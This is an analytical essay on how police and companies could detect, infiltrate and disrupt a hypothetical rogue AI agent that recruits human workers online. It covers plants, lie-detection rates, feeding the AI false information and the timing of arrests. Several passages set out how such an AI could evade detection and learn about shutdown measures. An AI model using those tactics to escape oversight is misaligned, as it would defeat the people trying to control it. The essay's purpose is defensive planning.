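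A rogue AI could have hired people without being detected. *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, who would not be very surprised if a few rogue AIs already existed. He thinks they would probably be ineffective and would not last long without human help. On RentAHuman, an account called "Cursor Agent" posted seven software and design tasks, apparently from inside a programming tool. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that such an assistant could hire people without the programmer's knowledge, but they could not tell whether this one had, and the workers would have been even less able to tell.

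### Workers who do not know the purpose

Krook argues that a hired worker's guilt depends on what the worker knows. Suppose an AI agent helping a bank robber hires one person to rent a van and another to drive it to an address. If neither knows about the robbery, English law treats them as "innocent agents" and blames whoever used them. To be guilty as an accessory, a worker must know at least the essential facts of the crime. A worker who suspects something and deliberately avoids asking may count as knowing.

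When an AI plans a crime by itself, there may be no one to blame. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI as a person. A court therefore can't convict it. Its user may not have wanted a crime, and its developer may not have foreseen one. If the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify. Krook warns that the police would then have a strong incentive to find a way to hold the worker responsible.

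The police might do better to treat him as a possible informant. He already works for the network, his identity is real, and he may not have committed a crime. His messages could also show whether the AI departed from its user's instructions, which Krook thinks investigators might be unable to learn any other way. Under current law, he has a reason to come forward early, because carrying on after he becomes suspicious could make him guilty. If the police ask him to stay in the network, he can no longer rely on ignorance, so he would need their formal authorisation for further tasks.

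Krook proposes that workers should have a duty to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents, for example by making checks before accepting a huge transfer of money. Krook also proposes strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent, where the risk is common knowledge. These rules would make some people refuse suspicious work, which would hurt an AI recruiter. But strict liability could also discourage workers from reporting jobs they had already done, because they might be confessing to a crime. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting workers who report promptly.

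Many workers will never have anything to report. Pérez Colomé found a listing that offered €9 to walk slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. The listing gave no reason, but somebody did it. If each of 200 workers had a 1% chance of becoming suspicious and going to the police, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. But the police would probably ignore a single complaint about walking in circles unless they could connect it to other tasks.

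### What a marketplace gives the police

Investigators could make that connection using a marketplace's records. RentAHuman gives each posting account an identifier that stays the same when the displayed name changes. The account that posted 20 listings used three names, including "Claude", but Mehta and Deshkumar could link them using public data. The site also has payment records and worker profiles that include locations and cryptocurrency wallets. Like the control panel of the ransomware group Hive, the database connects people who have never heard of each other. There is no public sign that police have used RentAHuman's records in this way, but they could presumably demand them with a court order.

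The records might lead to the AI's operator. If the AI is acting against the operator's wishes, the operator is a witness with good reason to help and may be able to shut the AI down. The records would be less useful if the AI had opened the account with stolen details or was running on computers that nobody responsible controlled. They could also end early, because a careful AI would have reason to send workers to outside services for contact or payment, as eighteen of the February listings did.

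Police could also apply for the jobs. One of the two researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The employer never accepted the application or paid. Applying was easy, but it revealed almost nothing about the employer.

Competition is a bigger obstacle than screening. The median listing attracted 29 applications. If an employer with one opening chooses at random, an undercover officer has about a 3% chance of getting the job, and would have to apply for about 20 such jobs to have an even chance of getting at least one. Asking the site's existing workers to report suspicious employers might be cheaper, and these workers would have genuine histories.

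Employers' demands for proof also favour real workers over invented ones. In YeckehZaare's sample, 31% of listings asked for some proof of identity, and 49% required workers to do something in the physical world. Among listings labelled as coming from agents or bots, 75% required physical tasks. YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis, because there were so few posters and the labels may be wrong. If it holds up, software decoys would be unable to do most of the agent-posted jobs.

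An AI trying to conceal its activity might avoid a site that advertises itself to AI agents. It could instead use an ordinary freelance marketplace, where it would be one employer among many, but those sites keep records too. RentAHuman has little specialist competition so far. When YeckehZaare checked two rivals in August 2026, one had no open listings and the other had four.

### Barring AI agents from making first contact

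In *When AI Agents Recruit*, Yeo (2026), a terrorism researcher in Singapore, proposes a law prohibiting AI agents from contacting people unsolicited, even for harmless purposes. Yeo worries about agents that find vulnerable people, befriend them through invented personas and draw them into extremist groups. Such agents could not work without reaching strangers, so the ban would stop recruitment before the first message. The law would also forbid agents to run invented personas on the open web, and social media companies would have to link each account to a human. Yeo acknowledges that there is no evidence yet of organised groups using chatbots to radicalise people.

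A misaligned AI would not obey the law, so the ban would depend on how well companies enforced it. Linking accounts to humans would make false identities like those in the AISI case harder to create, and would help police trace the accounts that remained. These measures would burden everyone with a good reason to be anonymous online, and businesses whose agents send useful messages to strangers.

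The proposal might not cover RentAHuman, because workers there make first contact by answering an advertisement. That gap could help the police, because an AI that has to advertise is easier to infiltrate than one that can approach people first and choose those whose long online histories make them unlikely to be plants.

Yeo does not mention an exception for the police, whose decoy personas would break the same rules. A decoy that waited for others to write first would obey the ban on first contact but still break the ban on invented personas. If lawmakers exempted the police and the ban worked, most of the AI personas left online would be police decoys, and a recruiter who recognised one as software could be fairly sure the police were running it. But if social media companies marked accounts as human and secretly gave police decoys the same mark, recruiters might trust those decoys more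 than they do now.

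## How often recruiters were deceived, and whether an AI would do better

Human recruiters have built networks in which from 2% to nearly 100% of the members were plants. The table gives the closest available figure to a penetration rate for each case, though some figures are disputed and several cases have no usable number.

| Recruiter | How it screened recruits | Penetration rate or nearest figure | What penetration achieved |
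|---|---|---|---|
| Émigrés and foreign services dealing with the Trust, 1920s | Interviews, and border crossings that looked like proof | No count, but Soviet police controlled the whole organisation | Drew Savinkov and Reilly into Russia and spread false information |
| German intelligence in Britain, 1940–45 | Comparing agents' reports | Close to 100% of working agents | Supported the Normandy deception |
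| Britain's SOE in the Netherlands, 1942–43 | Security checks in radio messages | Most agents sent; more than 50 captured | Destroyed the network |
| CIA in Cuba, to 1987 | Meetings in other countries | Nearly all agents | Sent false reports that reached three presidents |
| CIA in East Germany, 1980s | Few details are public | All agents, according to East German officers | Let East Germany decide what the CIA's agents reported |
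| American Communist Party, about 1962 | Hunts for informers | 18% to 25%, on a former FBI agent's estimate | Showed the FBI the party's dealings with Moscow |
| Ku Klux Klan, 1965 | Applications, which an informant vetted in Birmingham | About 6% (FBI) or 20% (a senator) | Helped to solve murders and spread distrust |
| Provisional IRA | Vetting by an internal security unit | No sound figure; one former soldier claimed 25% | Stopped some attacks, though Stakeknife's case probably cost more lives than it saved |
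| Islamic State planners, 2014–17 | Online conversation and recommendations | Plants in at least 5 of 8 American plots | Stopped several plots, but not the Garland attack |
| The Base, 2019 | Written application and group interview | 2% (1 of about 50) | Led to arrests and a collapse in membership |
| Whitmer plotters, 2020 | Introductions by members | 30% (3 of 10 on the night drive) | Stopped the kidnapping |
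| Hive and LockBit, 2022–24 | Entry fees at LockBit | No known plants among affiliates | Technical access gave police keys and records |
| Russian services hiring online, since 2022 | Almost none before the first job | Unknown | Unknown; authorities foiled 19% of recorded incidents by all methods |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because the figure for The Base is a share of members, the one for Cuba is a share of agents, and the one for Islamic State is a share of plots. The choice of unit can change the result a good deal. Three of the four members of Lutchman's group were plants, as was one of the four in El Bahnasawy's, so 100% of the two plots had a plant but only 50% of the members were plants.

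### Networks that nobody discovered

Historians can count only the networks they know about, and penetration is one of the main ways a network becomes known. A recruiter who never recruited a plant and attracted no attention is missing from the table. This selection bias makes human recruiters look easier to deceive than they were.

The Greek terrorist group 17 November shows how long a careful group can last. It began killing people in 1975, and police did not arrest any of its members until 2002, after a bomb went off in one member's hands. Three of its members were brothers. The group is famous because it claimed responsibility for its attacks. If it had instead moved money or rented buildings, as an AI's recruits might, it could have lasted as long without historians ever learning of it.

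The public record also leaves out some of the best penetrations, because the authorities do not announce a plant who is still in place and sometimes keep old operations secret to protect people or methods. This biases the record in the opposite direction from the omission of networks that were never penetrated. Those networks are probably the larger missing group, since small circles of friends and relatives are hard to enter, but there is no way to count either group.

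The highest rates in the table come from places where the opposing state controlled the whole territory. Cuban intelligence could arrest anyone the CIA recruited in Havana, and German forces in the Netherlands could meet British agents as they landed. Police in a democracy rarely have that much control, and the rates for The Base and the Klan were much lower. An AI that recruited in several democracies would usually have the same advantage as those two groups.

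The AI could lose that advantage on a marketplace such as RentAHuman. If the company that ran the site cooperated with the police, it could show an employer it found suspicious only worker profiles that the police controlled. Nearly all of the AI's applicants would then be plants, however many honest people were looking for work. The AI could move to another site if it noticed, but the list of applicants would look ordinary.

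### Judging whether an applicant is lying

An online recruiter starts with what applicants say about themselves, so its ability to recognise lies matters. People are poor at this. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments with 24,483 judges who had no training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, so they were somewhat inclined to believe what they heard.

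In early tests of language models, Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judge whether people recorded in 12 studies were lying. It did best on people talking about their friends, where it believed most speakers and was right 57.7% of the time. When it judged students whom interviewers had questioned about cheating, it called more than three-quarters of them liars. In one of the studies it recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an account from Michigan State University. A judge with that bias does especially badly when most people are honest, and with a realistic share of liars, Gemini's accuracy fell to 15.9% on interviews where human judges manage more than 70%.

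Newer models were less erratic but hardly more accurate. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), by the same two researchers, tested four models on 700 written statements, including hotel reviews, courtroom testimony and denials of cheating. Across 39,200 judgements the models were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly the human figure. Before each judgement, the researchers gave the model the main ideas of one of seven theories of deception. Depending on the theory, accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59%, but the share of statements the models believed ranged from 32% to 88%. Instructions could therefore make a model much more suspicious without making it much better at telling lies from truths.

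Software trained specifically to detect lies does better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 3,653 such models and found an average accuracy of 74.4% on text. Trained people who score a statement for particular features reach about 70%. More advanced software has barely improved accuracy in 25 years, and large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical methods. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so the strongest models of 2026 are missing. They might do better, but only to the extent that the text contains clues to deception.

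The 74.4% may also overstate how well the software would detect a planted informant. Fewer than a quarter of the models were tested on data from a different source than their training data, and accuracy in those tests was nearly five percentage points lower on average. About 64% of the reports dealt with outright invention, but a planted informant may need to invent very little. One who really works as a driver can tell the truth about his job, his debts and his family, and lie only about whom he talks to afterwards.

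Detectors that analyse video report much higher accuracy, though an AI that recruited by text would have no video to analyse. The system that Mulligan cited as 98% accurate, from *Deception detection based on micro-expression and feature selection methods* (Yuan, Shao and colleagues, 2025), reached 98.07% on one public set of recordings and 98.23% on another. Mulligan warned that its performance in the field would doubtless be less impressive. *Development of an Enhanced Machine Learning Model for Deception Detection* (2026), which combined faces and language, reported 88% on 3,720 real-life samples. But detectors often learn the peculiarities of one collection of recordings. *SVC 2025* (2025), a competition that tested them across several collections, described the general performance of such systems in that setting as unsatisfactory.

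### What the detection rates mean for a network

Putting these rates into the penetration formula shows how much each judge would help a recruiter if 10% of applicants were plants. The table assumes that every plant lies and every genuine applicant tells the truth.

| Judge | Plants caught | Genuine applicants rejected | Penetration rate | Chance of at least one plant among 25 recruits | Applicants needed for 25 recruits |
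|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0% | 0% | 10% | 93% | 25 |
| People | 47% | 39% | 8.8% | 90% | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2025 | 85.8% | 80.5% | 7.5% | 86% | 132 |
| Four language models, 2026 | about 46% | about 37% | 8.7% | 90% | 40 |
| Specialised text software | 74.4% | 25.6% | 3.7% | 61% | 36 |
| Laboratory video system | 98% | 2% | 0.2% | 6% | 28 |

Only overall accuracy is available for the last two rows, so their figures are calculated as if the systems did equally well on lies and truths. The figures for the four language models are calculated from their accuracy and the share of statements they classified as truthful, assuming an even mix of lies and truths.

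Human judgement and the 2026 language models would barely help the recruiter. Gemini catches 86% of plants, but it also rejects most honest applicants, so the share of plants among those accepted falls only to 7.5%. If it caught as many plants but rejected only 20% of honest applicants, that share would be 1.9%.

An AI could probably find enough people to replace those it rejected, since the median RentAHuman listing attracted 29 applications. But the rejected applicants would still have seen the advertisement. If 10% of those 29 people worked for the police, about three of them would know that somebody wanted the job done, even if the AI hired none of them.

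The specialised software reduces the penetration rate by almost two-thirds, but it might do worse than the table suggests. Loconte and colleagues estimated that when 90% of statements belong to one class, as when 90% of applicants are genuine, the average model is right 83.6% of the time. A recruiter that believed everyone would be right 90% of the time but would catch no plants, so a recruiter for whom one plant is a disaster might still prefer the software. Genuine applicants also lie. Dylan Earl exaggerated his experience to his Russian handlers, and a perfect lie detector would have rejected him.

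Plants could also get help with their answers from a language model. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that classified personal stories as true or false with 78% accuracy. They then asked people and the language model Llama 3.3 to rewrite false stories so that the detector would classify them as true. Each had up to ten attempts and saw the detector's result after every one. The people succeeded with 52.7% of the stories and Llama 3.3 with 90.6%.

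If plants applying for work did equally well and the detector still rejected 22% of genuine applicants, the penetration rate would be 11.4%, higher than with no screening. The rewriters had an easier task than real applicants would, because a recruiter would not normally show applicants how suspicious it was. But police with their own copy of the recruiter's detector could get that feedback in private.

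### What an AI could check instead

These experiments test only whether a judge can recognise a lie from what somebody says. Markowitz and Levine point out that the two best ways to catch a liar, evidence and confessions, were unavailable in their tests. An AI recruiter could look for evidence by comparing an applicant's story with public records and old posts, and could do so for thousands of people at little cost. It would also remember every answer, so it could catch a plant who forgot a detail of his cover story months later.

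Such checks would work mainly against undercover officers. Suppose half the plants are officers and half are informants. A check that catches 95% of the officers, none of the informants and 5% of genuine applicants would reduce the penetration rate from 10% to 5.8%, and nearly all the remaining plants would be informants. If the police responded by sending only informants, the check would catch no plants, and the rate would rise to 10.5% because the AI would still reject some genuine applicants.

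Knowing why someone might lie can be more revealing than how he speaks. *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which judges who knew a speaker's incentive to lie could tell lies from truth almost perfectly. But the researchers had created an incentive that predicted lying and then told the judges about it. An informant's incentive may be a private agreement with prosecutors, so to an online recruiter, he and an honest applicant both appear to want the money.

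An AI would have no career to protect, so it could reassess an agent without the embarrassment that led CIA, SOE and German officers to overlook warning signs. But an AI trained to complete tasks might be too ready to accept a report that the task was complete.

An AI could also drop recruits with little loss. If 88 of its 1,000 recruits were plants, and a comparison of their work cast suspicion on half of the plants and a tenth of the others, the AI would suspect 44 plants and 91 genuine recruits. The IRA sometimes killed people it wrongly suspected, but an AI could stop writing to all 135, which would cut the penetration rate from 8.8% to 5.1%. It could repeat the exercise for as long as replacements were available, but each group of replacements would bring in new plants, and some of the people it dropped might take their messages to the police.

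Dividing work into small pieces has a similar drawback. If 8.8% of recruits are plants and one person does the whole job, the police have an 8.8% chance of learning all of it. If four people each do a quarter, the police have a 31% chance of learning at least part of it. Dividing the work therefore suits an AI when each piece reveals little on its own, but not when one piece, such as the address of a building full of servers, reveals the rest.

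Mulligan proposes that intelligence stations let an AI handle the first contact with walk-ins. Current systems could already help recognise some problematic visitors, and later ones might recognise sophisticated dangles. Much of the benefit is that case officers would not have to reveal themselves to dangerous people, and staff outside the intelligence service could send unsuitable visitors away. An AI recruiter has no officers to protect, and it would also lack Mulligan's next stage, in which a human officer decides whether to meet the people who passed.

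The value of meeting a recruit in person is debatable. *The Digital Case Officer*, by the think tank SCSP, maintains that espionage depends on human intuition, empathy and trust, which an algorithm cannot replicate. Bond and DePaulo's figures give little reason to trust intuition for catching liars. But a meeting can reveal more than a person's manner, as al-Sudani would have found if he had visited Lutchman.

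### Many copies with the same mistakes

Human recruiters make different mistakes, so a second opinion can help. If two people each miss 53% of plants and their errors are independent, about 28% of plants will get past both. Two copies of a model that see the same evidence will tend to miss the same plants, so the second copy adds little.

Using a different company's model would help less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models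 from three companies, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés, and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers chose their models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers' rankings had been independent, about 0.3% would have got none. A police officer might be more interested in the applicants who got many interviews, because a résumé that appeals to one model will probably appeal to several.

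Some of this agreement is reasonable, since some applicants really are better and some questions are hard for everybody. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions are compared. None of these studies tested whether models make the same mistakes about who is a plant. The result is much less doubtful for copies of a single model than for models from different companies.

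Police could study those mistakes before sending anyone in. If the AI ran on a publicly available model, they could test cover stories on their own copy. If the model was secret, they could send decoy personas with different histories and see which got through. Human services have been vulnerable to this too. The KGB used Zhomov to exploit the CIA's informal rule about dangles. But a human service has many officers, and some at the CIA doubted him. An AI could vary its checks or change models to make the test results go out of date, but it would then judge its recruits less consistently.

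The police would have the same problem with their decoys. Fifty personas run on one model may make the same slips, so a recruiter that recognised one decoy might recognise the others.

### Feeding an AI false information

Once a plant is inside a network, the authorities can use him to pass feed material to the recruiter. Some early language models would have been easy to deceive. Markowitz and Hancock (2024) reported in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* that people rated 59% to 64% of statements as true, while the models rated 67% to 99% as true. GPT-4 did not flag possible deception unless somebody raised the question. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) links this credulity to language models' tendency to agree with their users.

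Later results suggest that credulity may not be a fixed weakness. Gemini disbelieved most of the students in the cheating interviews, and the models tested in 2026 became trusting or suspicious depending on the theory they were given. An AI expecting infiltration could be made to doubt everything, but it would then doubt true reports too, as the CIA did under James Angleton.

How much an AI can check independently is a better guide to how easily the authorities could feed it false information. The CIA had independent evidence to check Tolkachev against, but little for checking its agents in Cuba. An AI might be very good at comparing a report with online records, satellite images or data from other computers. But it would mainly need people for things it could not see or do from a computer, where such evidence is scarcest. For example, it could check a courier's claim that a motorway was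 closed more easily than his description of what is inside a locked room.

An AI might badly want human reports on how people could shut it down. Mulligan expects governments to hide the existence and operation of AI "off-switches" from the systems they are meant to control. An AI that hired somebody to find out about them would be seeking information its opponents had kept off computers. If that person were a plant, they could describe a shutdown system that did not exist, and the AI would have little to check the description against.

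The authorities could also produce many more false reports than Garbo and his MI5 handler could. Mulligan describes how a dishonest agent could give a language model his earlier reports and get new ones that fit them, and police could do the same for a group of planted agents. An AI recruiter's perfect memory would be less of an advantage against false reports that software had kept consistent.

Mulligan also imagines a government that hides its important telephone calls among ten times as many fake ones. A human agent who knew which calls had taken place could pick out the real ones, so Mulligan expects human sources to become more valuable as false material spreads. An AI recruiter could use human sources in the same way, but it would first have to identify which of its sources were genuine. Language models sometimes detect when a situation is staged, but it is unclear how reliably they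 would do so outside a test.

The AI could send a second stranger to confirm the first one's report, which would help if the two were independent. At a penetration rate of 8.8%, the chance that both are plants is only 0.8%. But police who controlled the place could defeat the check without a second plant by arranging what an honest visitor would see. Checking also lets more people into the secret. If the AI sent five strangers to inspect a building, there would be a 37% chance that at least one of them worked for the police, and the police might not have known about the building until then.

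## When to keep watching and when to make arrests

Police who have got inside a network must decide every day whether to keep watching or start making arrests. Another week of watching may reveal more members, show where the money comes from and produce better evidence for a trial, but it also gives members more time to hurt somebody or notice the police. Arrests stop those caught, but they usually end police access to the network and warn the remaining members.

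Two British terrorism investigations, in 2004 and 2006, left an unusually full record of how officials decided when to stop watching and make arrests. Public accounts of both describe cameras, bugs and intercepted messages rather than planted agents, but the timing problem is the same with either method.

### The plot against transatlantic flights

In the summer of 2006 a group in London was planning to blow up airliners bound for North America with liquid explosives disguised as soft drinks. Its contact in Pakistan was Rashid Rauf, a militant from Birmingham who had arranged bomb-making training for some of the plotters, according to The National's *US officials accused of hampering Scotland Yard terror investigation*. *Airline bomb plotters case threatened by US fears* (2009) describes how police filmed the suspects, checked their purchases and rubbish, and bugged their cars. A specialist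 unit also tracked their bank accounts, and more than 800 officers worked on the surveillance, according to Dawn.

By 8 August the group's leader, Abdulla Ahmed Ali, had chosen seven flights. The prosecution argued that the plotters had enough material for 20 bombs (*Ahmed Ali & Ors, R. v*, Court of Appeal, 2011). They still had to finish preparing the explosive, buy tickets and assemble the devices.

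British and American officials disagreed about how much time this left. A senior British official told NBC News that August that an attack was not imminent, because nobody had bought a ticket and some suspects had no passport. The British wanted at least another week of surveillance. They were willing to let one suspect carry out part of a dry run, which the Americans opposed. According to The Cipher Brief's review of Aki Peritz's book *Disruption*, at least one British official suggested letting the plotters board with their bombs, then having the captains announce a mechanical fault so police could arrest the men. This would have produced excellent evidence, but a plotter could have set off a bomb on the runway.

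Andy Hayman, who ran counter-terrorism operations at Scotland Yard, thought the Americans "lost their nerve". The White House denied any disagreement. According to an American account, AviationPros' *U.S. Responded to Plot with Speed, Secrecy*, the British were already finalising their arrest plans on 4 August, so the two sides may have been only days apart. J.R. Seeger, a former operations officer who reviewed Peritz's book for the CIA's journal in 2022, also thinks the book exaggerates the quarrel. He considers some tension normal, because police want the strongest possible case while intelligence services mainly want to disrupt the plot.

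Pakistan settled the matter by arresting Rauf on 9 August. Hayman strongly suspected that the Americans were involved, and said nobody had told the British beforehand. A Pakistani official quoted by The Washington Times (2006) said the arrest led an accomplice in Karachi to telephone a suspect in Britain and tell him to go ahead urgently. If so, the arrest nearly hastened the attack it was meant to prevent. British police had to act within hours and arrested 24 people. *US interference 'allowed terror gang to escape'* (Bennetto, 2006) reported security sources' claim that a second group of suspects got away, but no public evidence has confirmed it.

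### What the timing did to the trials

The early arrests left prosecutors without airline tickets as evidence. The Times' *Cheney 'put airline bomb plot case in jeopardy with arrest order'* called such tickets the ultimate proof of what the plotters intended. At the first trial, in 2008, three defendants suggested that they had meant to cause an explosion at one well-known place or in a café, with few deaths or none. The jury convicted Ali and two others of conspiracy to murder but could not agree on whether aircraft were the target.

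Tickets might have settled that question, and so might coded emails between the plotters and Pakistan that American intelligence had intercepted in 2006. *NSA Intercepts Used to Convict Liquid Bombers* (Schneier, 2009) quotes a report that the Americans refused to let prosecutors use the emails at the first trial, because Rauf would then have learned that they were reading his messages. Two years after the arrests, officials were still choosing between watching and prosecuting. By the second trial, in 2009, Rauf was reportedly dead and prosecutors could use the emails. The jury convicted the three men of plotting to destroy aircraft.

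That jury also acquitted three of the alleged suicide bombers of taking part in the aircraft plot. Tickets in their names would have been strong evidence against them, but further surveillance might also have shown that Ali had never told them the target. A jury at a third trial convicted them of conspiracy to murder in 2010. After four trials, courts had convicted eight people of conspiracy to murder and two of lesser offences. The early arrests therefore made the prosecution slower and less certain but did not ruin it.

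### Crevice and the two men from Leeds

Operation Crevice had forced a similar decision two years earlier. *Could 7/7 Have Been Prevented?* (2009), a report by the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, describes how MI5 began by watching a network that sent money and supplies to al-Qaida. In February 2004 MI5 found that one member, Omar Khyam, was planning a bomb attack in Britain. Staff at a storage depot told the police that somebody was keeping 600 kg of fertiliser there, and MI5 secretly replaced it with a harmless substance.

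The swap made waiting safer, but MI5 could not be sure the group had no other fertiliser. In March the plotters began to talk about leaving the country, and MI5 thought this might mean they were about to attack. Police arrested the main suspects between 29 March and 1 April, and a jury convicted five of them in 2007.

MI5 also knew at the time of three meetings between Khyam and two men from the Leeds area, Mohammed Siddique Khan and Shazad Tanweer. Surveillance teams twice followed their car back to West Yorkshire, and officers checked the car and several addresses. MI5 did not formally identify the men. It had heard them discuss fraud but not the bomb plot, so it gave them a low priority. On 7 July 2005, Khan, Tanweer and two other men killed 52 people on London's transport system.

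Waiting a few more days before arresting Khyam probably would not have prevented this, because MI5 already had leads to Khan and lacked the staff to pursue them. Crevice had produced more than 4,000 telephone contacts, and soon after the arrests another bomb plot absorbed most of MI5's resources. In 2004 MI5 had reasonable coverage of only 6% of its known targets, and 52 targets in its top category had no coverage.

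The watchers also missed information because they were trying not to be seen. On the evening of 21 February they kept their distance from a house where Khyam was having dinner, since he was more likely to notice them the longer they followed him. MI5 discovered only after the London bombings that Khan had talked to Khyam in a bugged car that evening about an "operation" across the Pakistani border.

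The committee thought it very possible that 15 months of surveillance would have revealed the plan to bomb London. But fully covering everyone like Khan would have taken several hundred thousand officers, and MI5 had 3,500. Khan also may not have had such a plan for much of that time. In November 2004 he recorded a farewell to his daughter before going to Pakistan, where he expected to die. The committee concluded that MI5's decisions were reasonable.

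Lady Justice Hallett, the coroner at the victims' inquests, was more critical of how MI5 had assessed the two men. According to the BBC's *Could MI5 have stopped 7/7 bombers?*, she called them "plainly more than minor criminals" because they had repeatedly met a known attack planner as his plans neared completion. However, the home secretary told Parliament that Hallett had found the evidence did not justify concluding that any organisation's failings had caused or contributed to the deaths (Hansard, 2011).

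### A rule for waiting

A simple rule is to wait another day only while

V > aA + dD

V is the expected value of what the police will learn that day. The chance of an attack that they fail to stop is a, and A is the harm it would do. The chance that the suspects discover the surveillance is d, and D is what the police would lose as a result, such as evidence or suspects who escape.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one more day of watching has a 40% chance of identifying another member, which the police value at 10 points, so V is 4. They put the daily chance of an attack at 0.1% and its harm at 1,000 points, and the daily chance of discovery at 2% and its harm at 50 points. The expected loss is 1 + 1 = 2, which is less than V, so they should wait. If V then falls by 10% a day as they find fewer new people, it drops below 2 on the eighth day, and they should make the arrests.

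| Situation (all numbers invented) | Expected gain from one more day | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 4 | 2 | Wait |
| Eighth day | 1.9 | 2 | Arrest |
| First day, but the chance of an attack rises to 1% | 4 | 11 | Arrest |
| First day, but the chance of discovery rises to 50% | 4 | 26 | Arrest |

*What do the latest arrests tell of the UK Terror Threat?*, published by RUSI, a British think tank, gives three usual reasons for making arrests early, and each changes one term in the rule. An imminent plot raises *a*. If the police already have enough evidence to prosecute, *V* is low. An arrest abroad that will alert the suspects, as Rauf's did, raises *d*.

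The rule also explains how British and American officials could disagree without either being careless. If the Americans had put the daily chance of an attack at 0.5% instead of 0.1%, their expected loss would have been 6, and they would have wanted arrests on the first day. *Case 20* (Puhl, 2011) estimates that the bombs could have killed perhaps 2,700 people. At that toll, a 0.1% daily chance of failing to stop the attack means 2.7 expected deaths for each day of waiting.

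Police can often reduce the danger instead of choosing between waiting and arresting. In the example, if swapping the fertiliser cut the expected harm of an attack from 1 to 0.2, they could watch for 12 days instead of 7. The FBI did something similar when it gave decryption keys to Hive's victims while it was still watching the group.

The hardest number to estimate is a. The Garland attack, for example, surprised even the undercover officer who was there. But sometimes the harm is nearly certain. When Stakeknife told his handlers in advance about an abduction, no plausible value of V could have justified keeping quiet.

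Police can also be misled by looking only one day ahead. If the suspects are due to meet their paymaster on Friday, it may be worth waiting through Wednesday and Thursday even if the police expect to learn nothing on either day. They should then compare the total gain through Friday with the total risk.

### Why arrests alone would not stop an AI recruiter

Arresting an AI's operatives leaves the AI free to recruit more. Suppose it has 40 operatives and can hire five more a day. If police arrest 20 of them, the AI can replace them in four days, and it now has good reason to think that somebody has infiltrated its network. The arrests might still be right, because an operative with a bomb is dangerous whoever hired him. But they would protect people only from the jobs those 20 were doing.

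Rauf is a partial human parallel. He escaped from custody in Pakistan, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Rashid Rauf and the New York City Subway Bombing Plot* describes him as the alleged contact for another plot against Britain in 2008. Rauf had to escape before he could find new recruits, whereas an AI could keep hiring while the police interviewed its earlier recruits.

Even without arrests, an AI might notice the police because too many of its jobs were failing. If 20% of jobs normally fail, an operative has a 0.8% chance of three failures in a row, so about two in a group of 300 ordinary operatives would have such a run by chance. An AI that reacted to every such run would drop genuine recruits, but waiting for stronger evidence would give the police more time. The AI can see results from the whole network at once, whereas a human handler with a dozen agents might put three failures down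 to chance.

The strongest reason to keep watching is that operatives' messages and payments may lead to the AI's accounts, money and computers. A handler's account was valuable in an al-Qaida investigation. In April 2009, British police arrested eleven men in north-west England several weeks earlier than planned, after a senior officer accidentally exposed the operation (Dejevsky, 2009, *Quick's error forced seizure of suspects 'weeks ahead of schedule'*). British prosecutors did not charge any of them with terrorism. But Just Security reports that one of the men, Abid Naseer, had been writing to a handler who used the same email address with Najibullah Zazi, an American resident whom Naseer had never met. Investigators kept watching the address after the arrests, and the FBI found Zazi that September when he wrote to it about his plan to bomb the New York subway.

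The waiting rule works differently when the police are looking for the AI's computers, because the daily gain from watching need not shrink. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that each day of watching gives the police a 1% chance of finding the computers, and that shutting them down is worth 500 points. V is then 5 points a day for as long as the search lasts, compared with an expected loss of 2. Under the rule, the police should keep watching, even though the AI has a 2% chance of discovering them each day, which leaves them only about a one in three chance of finding the computers first.

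That result holds only if finding the computers is worth a lot. If the AI has copies elsewhere, seizing one set might be worth only 100 points, or 1 point a day, and the police should make arrests once they stop learning anything else. The daily chance of an attack may also be higher than it looks, because the police can see only the jobs their plants know about.

### Who would have to act together

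No single organisation could do all of this. Police can run undercover agents, get warrants and arrest operatives. The platforms the AI uses for recruitment store its messages and can close its accounts, and payment firms can trace and freeze its money. AI developers may be able to recognise their own model, preserve its records and cut off its access to computing. If the model is running on somebody else's machines, the police would also need the hosting company's help.

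Unless they coordinate, these organisations would probably act at different times. A platform that finds a fraudulent account normally closes it, and a payment firm that suspects a crime may freeze the money. Either step could warn the AI while the police were still looking for its computers. To prevent this, law enforcement agencies in the United States can ask a bank in writing to keep a suspicious account open. A platform would need similar legal protection before it knowingly let an AI continue recruiting people.

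For Crevice, MI5 and the police set up a joint group that met often, shared secret intelligence and formally decided when to make arrests. A group for an AI case would also need people from the companies, which would make secrets harder to keep. If each organisation has a 1% chance a day of giving the operation away, the chance of exposure within 30 days is 26% with one organisation and 70% with four. So it makes sense to bring in each company only when the police need its help, though a company that hasn't been told about the operation may close an account at the wrong moment.

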